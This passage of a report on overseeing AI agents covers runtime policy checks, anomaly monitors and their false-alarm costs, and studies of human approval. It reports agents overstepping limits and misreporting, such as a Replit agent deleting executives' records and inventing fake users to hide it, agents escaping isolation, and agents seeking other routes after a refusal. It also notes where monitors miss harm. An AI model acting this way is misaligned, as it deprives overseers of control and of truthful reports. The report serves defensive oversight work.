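Other rules set the order of actions or limit their number. The invoice agent might have to wait for a clerk to phone the supplier before it changes any bank details. A support agent might be able to open no more than 30 records an hour, which would slow a theft even if every email looked innocent.

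Joshi and colleagues name several systems that consider more than one action at a time. SEAgent traces how information flows between agents and tools. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents, including rules about the order of events, and estimates whether a whole series of actions complies. MI9, designed in a financial-services setting, compares events with permitted patterns and restricts a misbehaving agent step by step. Joshi and colleagues' own system judges each action separately, so to enforce the rule about email, it would need other software to report that the agent had already read a customer record.

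### A policy language with duties and exceptions

Joshi and colleagues' system, AgenticRei, focuses on what a rule can express. It uses Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. They argue that widely used policy engines such as OPA and Cedar can decide whether to allow an action, but have no built-in way to state what must happen next.

AgenticRei intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A policy engine then looks for matching rules and permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default if no rule permits it. An error or a timeout also leads to a denial. If the engine refuses, the agent receives a message explaining which policy the action would have violated.

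Five example policies show what the language can do.

| Subject | Rule | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | Any agent may read a public document, and none may delete a user record | Ordinary permissions and prohibitions |
| **Software** | An agent may install software on a managed computer, but must notify the head of information security | A duty that follows from a permission |
| **Data export** | No agent may export regulated data without a credential from a named compliance authority | An explicit priority between conflicting rules |
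| **Health records** | No agent may read protected health information | A rule for a whole category, which covers new types of record automatically |
| **Payments** | No agent may make a high-value payment without approval from a named treasury authority | A combination of prohibition, priority, duty and exception |

In the health example, a hospital can add a new type of record, such as genetic test results, without changing the policy. The prohibition applies to the new type once somebody has correctly classified it as health information.

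In the payments example, the treasury's approval activates a permission that overrides the prohibition. The permission carries a duty to file a report with the US agency for financial crimes within 15 days. An exception, known as a dispensation in Rei, waives this duty for certain exempt customers. Joshi and colleagues also define a high-value payment in the policy, to prevent authority creep. They have not yet worked out a formal procedure for letting a junior team add rules without overriding those of a higher authority.

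The same example shows how hard it is to write such policies correctly. As printed, it contains no rule that permits small payments, so the system would refuse them all unless another policy allowed them. The permission also sets no minimum payment size, so a small payment with treasury approval would trigger the report too. Joshi and colleagues recognise that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that Rei lacks a tool for finding conflicts before a policy goes live. They suggest that a language model could draft the rules and formal methods could verify them. Formal checks can find contradictions, but somebody still has to notice when a rule the company intended, such as permission for small payments, is missing.

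Duties are also harder to enforce than prohibitions. The system can record a duty before the agent receives the result of its action, track the deadline and alert someone if it passes, but it cannot make the agent comply. If an agent must file a report after a payment, for example, the money has already gone by the time the system alerts anyone that the report is late. Joshi and colleagues propose requiring a signed receipt from the recipient as proof that the agent has done its duty.

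For each decision, the system records the rule that applied, the issuers of any credentials and a digital fingerprint of the policy then in force, so an investigator could tell which version of the rules allowed a payment. But the record leaves out the values in the request, so it is not enough to reconstruct the whole decision. It also has no built-in way to reveal tampering.

The only tests so far measured speed. On a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to choose its next step. The prototype checks only that a credential's issuer is named on a list of trusted issuers and does not verify the signature, so a forged approval could pass. Joshi and colleagues report no trial against an agent or attacker trying to evade the rules, and they do not try to protect the model's reasoning from manipulation. They compare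 their system to the security rules of an operating system, which cannot stop a user from being tricked into running a malicious program but can limit what the program does.

### Singapore's safeguards for agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has proposed a similar checkpoint for banks. It published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026. SAFR is a specification for enforcing an institution's rules at the moment an agent proposes to act. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither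 regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how SAFR works. Each proposed action comes with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components use the envelope:

- *Agent identity* checks the agent against its entry in a register before anything else happens.
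- The *controls repository* holds the rules, which come from the institution's policies, regulation, the terms of each product and the user's own instructions.
- The *disposition engine* compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. "Observe" presumably means recording an action without intervening.
- The *audit log* keeps a record of every decision. The system can add entries but not remove them, and any tampering shows.

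Suppose a company's treasury agent tries to move €80,000 between two of the company's own accounts because salaries are due tomorrow. The envelope contains the proposed transfer, the reason for it, and the account balances and payroll total as evidence. The bank confirms which agent sent the request and finds that the company allows internal transfers of up to €100,000, so the transfer goes through automatically. If the agent tried to send the same amount to an outside account, the bank might escalate the request to the company's treasurer.

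The reason and the evidence are useful additions to what AgenticRei checks, because a reviewer who receives an escalated payment can see what it is for. But if the agent supplies the reason, an attacker who has misled the agent may also have shaped that reason. Evidence the bank can check itself, such as the balances, deserves more weight.

Rajah & Tann Asia reports that institutions have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. This range suggests that the design is flexible, but it is little evidence of how often SAFR stops a bad action. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has since released open-source software that implements SAFR so that others can experiment with it.

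A bank can put a checkpoint on its own agents more easily than on its customers' agents. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports a speech of 19 November 2026 in which Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, advised consumers not to give agents their passwords. A bank cannot tell whether an agent using a customer's password has the customer's full authority or is following the customer's instructions. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol for the next phase of SAFR. With it, the bank would learn the agent's identity, origin and reliability, whom it represents, and what authority and instructions it has. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent its own secure channel.

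MAS will also set up a sandbox in which agents manage companies' cash and make payments with digital money. A checkpoint for each action may not be enough for such agents. Tan reports that Chia warned customers' agents could move money faster and for smaller gains, which affects how much ready cash banks need. If thousands of agents moved their owners' savings to a slightly better rate on the same afternoon, every transfer could comply with the rules and the bank could still run short of cash.

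### Looking for failures that no rule covers

Rules catch only the failures their writers anticipated, so Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated systems that monitor an agent's behaviour as it runs, flag anomalies, and stop the agent or call a person. Its 13 authors include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks. The paper ranks agents by how much they influence digital environments and concentrates on Levels 3 to 5, where agents act over several steps and add their own errors to those of the underlying model. This scale differs from Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which depend on the user's role.

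Three factors determine how much detection an agent needs.

| Factor | More detection | Less detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Stakes**: how serious a failure could be | Handles sensitive personal or financial data, affects people's health or safety, creates legal liability, changes critical code | Schedules meetings, summarises documents, drafts a CV |
| **Reversibility**: how easily someone can correct it | Makes payments, deletes or overwrites data, sends messages | Works in a test environment, or through outside services that sometimes allow a reversal |
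| **Affordances**: what the agent's design enables it to do | Chooses and combines tools itself, remembers earlier sessions, plans at length | Uses predefined tools and workflows, with limited memory |

The invoice agent scores high on stakes and low on reversibility, and the company can do little about either. The company has more control over the agent's affordances. It could fix the order of the steps and clear the agent's memory after each invoice, which would leave fewer kinds of failure to look for. An agent that summarises documents, one of the examples of low stakes, is harmless only if it cannot also send them to someone.

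No single check catches everything, so Partnership on AI wants detection before an action, during it and across several steps. For the invoice agent, a check before the payment might compare the account number with the one on file. A check during the work might stop the agent if it called the payment tool 50 times in a minute. A check across steps might detect that the agent had begun to edit purchase orders shortly before paying the matching invoices.

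IMDA gives more practical detail. A deployer can use statistics to find unusual behaviour, have other agents monitor the agent, or set alerts for specific events such as attempted unauthorised access. Monitoring the user's exchanges with the agent, its tool calls and its reasoning separately makes it easier to find where a failure began. The response should match the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may require pausing the agent until a person has reviewed the alert, and after a catastrophic failure the deployer may need to shut the agent down and use a fallback. Nobody should be able to delete the logs of failed runs. Stopping an agent partway through a job can also do damage, for example if it has closed an old supplier account but not yet opened the new one. The deployer should therefore decide in advance when it is safe to stop the agent.

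Partnership on AI also cites safety-critical industries as evidence that failure detection reduces harm. This supports the principle, but failures are often easier to detect in those industries. A sensor in a chemical plant can check pressure against a known safe range, but no comparable gauge exists for detecting that an agent has misunderstood its task.

Even well-resourced organisations struggle to oversee agents while they run. In October 2026 the evaluator METR reported gaps in the system a leading AI laboratory used to monitor its own agents. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee.

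### The false-alarm problem

A detector that sounds very accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- real alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alerts: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- total: 1,094, of which about 9% are real

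If each alert takes three minutes to judge, the company needs about 55 hours of work a day, or seven full-time reviewers, who will find nothing wrong in ten out of 11 cases. Five harmful actions still get through. A separate problem is how well people do this work when they have little reason to expect that the next alert will be real.

The company could have the detector automatically block every action it flags. That would save the reviewers' time but stop 999 legitimate actions a day. Longer tasks would be interrupted more often. If a harmless task has 20 steps and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, about 18% of such tasks will be stopped at least once.

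Improving the detector helps only if the improvement is of the right kind.

| Change | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| The detector catches every harmful action | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| A second check examines each alert, and keeps 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones | 90 | 50 | 64% |
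| The detector covers only the 2,000 riskiest actions, which include 90 of the harmful ones | 86 | 19 | 82% |

Cutting false positives tenfold greatly changes the reviewers' work, while catching the last five harmful actions hardly affects it. The second check does even better, but it loses about five real alerts, and its figures hold only if it does not simply repeat the first detector's mistakes. Covering only the riskiest actions gives the reviewers the best list but misses the most harm, because the detector does not check ten of the harmful actions. That may be a good trade-off if the 2,000 actions it covers are payments and deletions and the rest are searches and summaries, but it would be a bad one if an attacker could do the damage through a series of searches.

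The share of alerts that are real depends on the number of harmful actions as well as on the detector. If better agents reduced harmful actions from 100 a day to ten, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alerts for nine or ten real ones. Monitoring therefore looks more wasteful as agents become safer, which is also when a company may be inclined to trust them with more.

### What monitoring costs

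Partnership on AI warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them. Srikumar and Nguyen break down the cost using the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, retrieve their credit histories and flag compliance risks.

The bank first has to store the evidence, but keeping every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents soon becomes impractical. The data is also split among several companies that do not share it, so the bank may be unable to reconstruct a case even if it is willing to pay.

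It then has to analyse the evidence quickly enough to intervene. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for violations of its policies, originally added 23% to the computing cost. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on the small share the light check flags.

The saving comes from running the thorough check on only a small share of the traffic. If thoroughly checking everything adds 23%, thoroughly checking 2% of the traffic adds about 0.5%, which leaves another 0.5% for the light check. However, anything the light check misses never reaches the thorough one. This may matter more for agents than for chatbots, because a dangerous answer often contains something recognisable, while a theft of customer data may consist of steps that each look routine. A light check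 for agents would probably also have to consider some of the history, which would add more overhead.

The remaining expense is staff to review what agents do. A reviewer at the bank needs patience and knowledge of banking to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement about a client or discriminated against them. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cyber security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

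They recommend that companies match monitoring to risk instead of to the engineering budget. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less monitoring than one that checks loan applications, and even for the loan agent the company should choose what to log. Network engineers made a similar choice when they began to record a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for detecting a general change in behaviour but poorly for catching a single event. A company that recorded one payment in 1,000 would almost certainly miss a single payment that emptied its account, so it should record every payment and only a sample of searches.

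Srikumar and Nguyen also want an industry-wide format for logs, which would record which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. This would help a bank whose agents depend on several suppliers. To protect privacy, the format would also limit what companies record, who may see it and how long they keep it. Agreeing on a format will take time, but companies can start grading their own monitoring before then.

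### Constraining agents or watching them

These costs strengthen the argument that companies should constrain agents by design, with sandboxes and limits on what agents can do, instead of monitoring them. A constraint works before the damage occurs, and it requires neither a reviewer for every alert nor an understanding of why the agent attempted an action.

Srikumar and Nguyen agree that constraints matter, but reply that they are enough on their own only if a company can predict how its agents will fail. Monitoring is for the failures it did not predict. They mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, which no one caught for two hours. A system that takes 100,000 actions a day would take more than 8,000 in that time.

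The Meta case supports both sides. Better limits on the agent's access might have prevented the exposure, but someone would have had to foresee the need for them. Faster detection would have shortened the exposure but not undone it, since people may copy data within minutes.

In other incidents, it is clearer whether a constraint or a monitor would have helped more. At PocketOS, a monitor would have had to recognise the deletion command and stop it before it ran, so a constraint would have been simpler and more reliable. The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger case for monitoring, because the agents escaped their isolation through unknown flaws, and OpenAI was not running the monitors that might have raised the alarm in time.

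The choice between prevention and monitoring depends mainly on whether a company can name the dangerous action in advance and reverse it afterwards. It can name "delete the live database" but cannot count on reversing it, so it should prevent the action rather than rely on an alert. It cannot list every way an agent might misread a customer's complaint, but it can usually correct the result, so monitoring is a reasonable main defence. The hardest cases are harms that are unforeseen and irreversible, such as a leak through a channel that nobody knew existed. For these, a company can limit how much data any one agent can reach, so that less leaks before somebody notices.

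Monitoring can also lead to new constraints. If reviewers discover that an agent has started editing purchase orders before paying them, the company can withdraw the agent's permission to edit them. The checkpoint will then block the next attempt, even if no one is watching.

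## Whether human supervision of agents works

When a runtime control escalates an action, a person has to decide whether to allow it. Pan and colleagues' survey of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work. Experiments in 2026 suggest that people miss most of the errors they are supposed to catch, although skill, feedback and better questions help.

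### What a supervisor needs

Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay €4,200 into a fraudster's account. The clerk who supervises it can prevent the loss only if she notices the request, understands what is wrong with it, and has the time to check it, the authority to refuse it and a working way to stop the agent. The speed and volume of requests can undermine all five conditions, and so can *automation bias*. This is the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, especially after it has worked well.

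| What she needs | Speed | Volume | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The error passes between two glances at the screen | One bad request arrives among hundreds of good ones | She expects good requests and stops looking |
| **Understanding** | The agent has changed its plan by the time she has read it | The log is too long to read | She accepts the agent's explanation as proof |
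| **Time** | Work stalls while she checks | With 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each | She cuts short a check she had time for |
| **Authority** | She cannot reach a manager before the payment is due | Each refusal adds to a backlog, and colleagues complain | She has to justify doubting a system with a good record |
| **Means of stopping** | The payment goes through before the stop command arrives | She stops one agent while its sub-agents carry on | Nobody has tested the off-switch, because nobody has needed it |

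When OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's email, she had no working way to stop it from her phone. Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents look for another route after someone denies a request, so if a clerk refuses a bank transfer, the agent might try to pay by card instead.

Understanding a single request may also not be enough. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who spent days building software with a coding agent from the company Replit and wrote his key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and invented 4,000 fake users to hide the damage. Huang argues that people authorise a task and systems check individual operations, while the harm comes from the whole sequence, so a log of 47 approvals does not show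 that anyone approved the result.

### Singapore's advice on approvals

IMDA recommends checkpoints for human approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Each request should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and should state the risk or give a confidence score. The form of the answer should suit the decision. A reviewer can simply allow or refuse access to a database, but editing an agent's plan may be more useful than rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require reviewers to write down their reasons before deciding. This slows them down, though after a few weeks they may paste in the same sentence every time.

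If the approver cannot be reached, or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse. The company also needs a deputy approver, or staff will soon be tempted to widen the agent's permissions so that it can work at night.

IMDA also advises deployers to audit the supervisors. Deployers can measure the override rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that supervisors reject or change, and how long supervisors take to respond. A low override rate may mean that people approve everything without reading it, and quick responses may mean automation bias or fatigue. Deployers can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Such a reviewer may be careless, or may be the only one reading the requests, so the deployer should examine the reviewer's decisions before correcting them.

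Reviewers need training in how agents fail and enough knowledge of the subject to judge the work. X0PA, a recruitment software company, teaches recruiters that its agents can misread unconventional careers. Recruiters approve the shortlist and the final choice. If they look only at the candidates the agent proposes, the training will not help a good applicant the agent left out.

### CodeBuddy's graded permissions

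Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval according to the risk of each type of action.

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Running commands | Approval, which can be permanent for a project or command |
| Making network requests | Approval |
| Calling outside tools | Rules that allow, ask or deny, with an extra check when a new tool server first connects |

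Users and organisations can adjust these defaults for each project. A prototype without access to live systems may justify looser rules for file edits, while a project with passwords or customer data needs stricter ones. CodeBuddy might ask for approval again, for example, if a command the user had permanently allowed for fetching documentation also tried to write an unexpected file.

It also explains complicated commands in ordinary language. In Tencent's example, the agent plans to back up a database, and the user reads that it will compress a full copy, save it in a backup folder and leave the original unchanged. This is much easier to judge than the command itself, but an explanation helps only if it mentions the risks, and this one omits that anyone who can open the folder will be able to read the whole database.

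Users need such explanations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

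Permanent approvals are the weakest part of the scheme in Tencent's CodeBuddy, because people tend to make them too broad. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allow every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Tencent gives no figures for how often its engineers refuse a request or how many bad commands they catch.

### What a low override rate means

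Suppose agents at two companies make 1,000 requests per company, and reviewers at each company reject nine, all of them bad. The override rate is 0.9% at both. But if the first company had ten bad requests and the second had 90, the reviewers missed one at the first and 81 at the second.

Planted errors can reveal the difference between the two companies' reviewers. Each company could add 50 bad requests to the queue, with the software set to discard them whatever the reviewer decides. The first company's reviewers would catch about 45 and the second's about five. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch an absurd payment may still miss a plausible one.

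Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how carefully people read these requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

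An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed six that the testers caught, so using both would have blocked 943, or 90%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

These results suit Anthropic, which wants its agents to run with fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also cites real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

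The test also shows that an override rate is a poor measure of safety. If the 3% of requests that users reject were all dangerous, and users caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests, about 22% of all requests would be dangerous, which is implausible. Users probably reject most of that 3% for other reasons, such as preferring a different method.

### Approval and experience

People approve agents' work more readily as they see more of it. Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code found that experienced users turned off approvals more often, but also interrupted the agent more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's early reviews to 36.8% in their late ones, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over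 the same period.

Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain the rising approval rate better than justified trust alone. They found that submissions were not getting smaller and that the rise remained after they accounted for the passage of time. However, a higher approval rate does not prove that more faulty code got through, since reviewers may have learned what they could safely accept. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval can reflect pressure to deliver. Software that learns a user's preferences from past clicks could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as consent.

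Even the experienced reviewers approved just over a third of the submissions, whereas users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The contrast suggests that people look more closely when they judge a whole piece of work, although finished code differs from a single command.

### How careful people miss errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to help. In two of the six, the agent's code was wrong but passed the checks provided. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

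In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did something beyond the required test, but in 23 cases this was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they misread it. One faulty program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer has to think of that test, and an approval button does not help her do so.

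Clearer presentation may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies with an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

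The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the prominent green ticks contributed. Singapore's short, clear requests could save reviewers time but leave them too confident, so a deployer should test whether a new format improves accuracy as well as speed.

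### *The Oversight Fallacy*

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that companies often make users responsible for supervising agents without giving them the means to do it. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team runs each agent under fixed conditions, then examines its results, logs and failures. Passi and Singh sat in on the team's discussions and interviewed people who build and use agents. The meetings they cite took place between October and December 2025.

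They identify four components of effective oversight:

- *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it fails
- *observation* of its steps as well as its results
- *control* over its tools, data and permitted actions
- *intervention* in time to correct a failure

Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems observed, builders had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

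**Auditing after the work.** An agent was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only by examining the agent's steps. Examining them can be slow. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

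**Monitoring during the work.** Another agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A researcher showed how he could check the analysis by graphing the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. Passi and Singh want builders to provide a few such cues in place of an endless log. But the graph can look right even when the labels are wrong. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame.

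The team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions before it started work. Brief instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions. Detailed ones took effort to write and could supply so much of the reasoning that success no longer showed the agent was competent. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

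Passi and Singh recommend that builders explain what each control does, adjust the amount of detail to the task and the user's expertise, and let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before they adopt a system. They should also decide who may halt an agent, cancel its credentials or demand a rerun, and give those people time and training. Teams and the organisation also need review procedures, so that individual users are not the only safeguard.

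The laboratory cases are convincing examples of a bad method producing an acceptable answer, but they come from one team and largely from conversations with two researchers. Because the team was testing agents, it had expected answers to compare with and a reason to look for faults. Ordinary users have neither, so supervision is probably harder for them. The monitoring case is weaker than the others because it describes a researcher explaining a graph rather than someone watching an agent work. Passi and Singh do not measure how often such failures occur or test whether their recommendations reduce them.

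### When supervision helps

Feedback made a large difference in the programming experiment. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing supervisors should therefore look first for people skilled in the work they will supervise.

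A visible failure may also make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, planting errors regularly might keep reviewers alert as well as measure how careful they are.

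People can improve the result by reviewing only part of an agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would have missed that the second system needed about a third more review.

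Supervisors can also act before anything goes wrong. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) set limits in advance and planned tasks with their agents, as well as watching them work and reviewing the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that planning is a good time to involve people. Some of the rejected plans will have been matters of taste, but the rejections at least show that people are reading the plans. A deployer could ask people to approve the plan and a few dangerous actions, and leave routine commands to automated checks.

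### Loss of skill

Handing work to agents can weaken supervision if supervisors need to know the work. In a 1983 article that Dissanayake and colleagues cite, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in when it fails. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Direct measurements of skill loss among people who supervise agents are still scarce.

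IMDA is also concerned that new staff may not learn their jobs, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that beginners learn from. A company may not notice this while its experienced employees remain, but it may later have nobody who can judge the agent's work or do it when the agent is unavailable.

Suppose the invoice agent fails for a week and 150 invoices arrive each day. If clerks are in practice and need five minutes per invoice, that is 12.5 hours of work a day, which two people can manage. If they are out of practice and need 15 minutes, it is 37.5 hours, enough to occupy five people for seven and a half hours each. A company that kept only two clerks would then fall further behind every day.

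IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job so that staff can stay in practice. The company could have its clerks process 5% of invoices by hand, which is seven or eight a day and takes less than an hour in total. If they do this before seeing the agent's answers, the company can also compare their answers with the agent's and find errors that a clerk might have approved.

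## Who is responsible, and what laws and regulators require

Skilled staff can catch some of an agent's mistakes, but somebody has to pay for the ones they miss. Suppose a bakery's manager asks its purchasing agent to buy 500 kg of gluten-free flour. The agent contacts a wholesaler's sales agent, the two agree on a product, and 500 kg of wheat flour arrives. The bakery has paid €1,000, and the wholesaler refuses to take food back.

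### Who might have caused the mistake

IMDA divides the companies and people behind an agent into six roles, and any of them could have contributed.

| Role | In the bakery's case | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Trained the model inside the purchasing agent | Knew that the model confuses similar product names but did not warn customers |
| **Platform provider** | Runs the software that hosts the agent | Cut off part of the product description |
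| **Tool provider** | Supplies the catalogue search | Returned an outdated product code |
| **System provider** | Built the purchasing agent | Did not make the agent compare the offer with the request |
| **Deployer** | The bakery | Let the agent buy from a new supplier without approval |
| **User** | The manager | Typed "GF flour" and assumed the agent would understand |

The wholesaler's sales agent has a similar chain behind it. Several faults may also have combined. An outdated product code would have done no harm if the purchasing agent had compared the offer with the request.

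IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. This helps the bakery's customers, who can complain to the bakery without finding out who trained the model. But the framework is voluntary and does not determine who is legally liable. It also cannot settle the dispute over the flour, because the wholesaler deployed an agent too.

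### PwC's division of duties

A company can be accountable as a whole while nobody inside it feels responsible. IMDA therefore suggests giving each team its own duties. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams test them for weaknesses, and users report faults.

Its example is PwC Singapore, a professional services firm that uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. PwC divides the duties four ways:

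- The *use case owner* confirms that the business needs the system, makes sure people oversee it, and remains accountable for its responsible use.
- The *technology risk team* advises on security, regulation, access rights and data sources.
- The *AI Factory*, PwC's development team, builds and maintains the system and watches for changes in the underlying models.
- The *end users* check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

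Most usefully, one team has the job of noticing model changes, which users could easily miss. The bakery could copy this by having its IT supplier watch for changes while the manager checks the first order of each new product. But in a business with five employees, the same person might own the system, assess its risks and approve its work, so nobody would check that person's judgement.

PwC's arrangement is also easier to run than most because its agents only write drafts. It is a less useful guide for an agent that completes a purchase before anyone has reviewed the order.

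### Contracts with suppliers

A deployer can use contracts to recover some of its losses from the companies behind the agent. IMDA advises deployers to look for terms on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if important terms are missing. They should also ask what the agent can do, how it handles data, and whether it keeps logs of its tool calls. If the supplier cannot provide enough control, the deployer can choose another product or give the agent a narrower job.

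A bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small business such as a bakery will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, expect suppliers to resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict. Confidentiality also limits what suppliers disclose, and customers may not know what to ask.

Regulators can strengthen the customer's position. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to obtain commitments from their suppliers of outsourced services. The suppliers must agree to disclose developments that could seriously affect their work, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues explain that this has led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms.

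### Contract and agency law

The dispute between the bakery and the wholesaler depends first on what their agents agreed.

| What the messages show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The bakery's agent ordered gluten-free flour, and the wholesaler sent wheat flour | The wholesaler broke the contract, just as if two people had made it |
| The bakery's agent ordered wheat flour, with no sign of a mistake | The bakery bears the loss and can try to recover it from its own suppliers |
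| The bakery's agent asked for gluten-free flour, then accepted an offer of wheat flour | The result depends on whether the wholesaler should have noticed the mistake |

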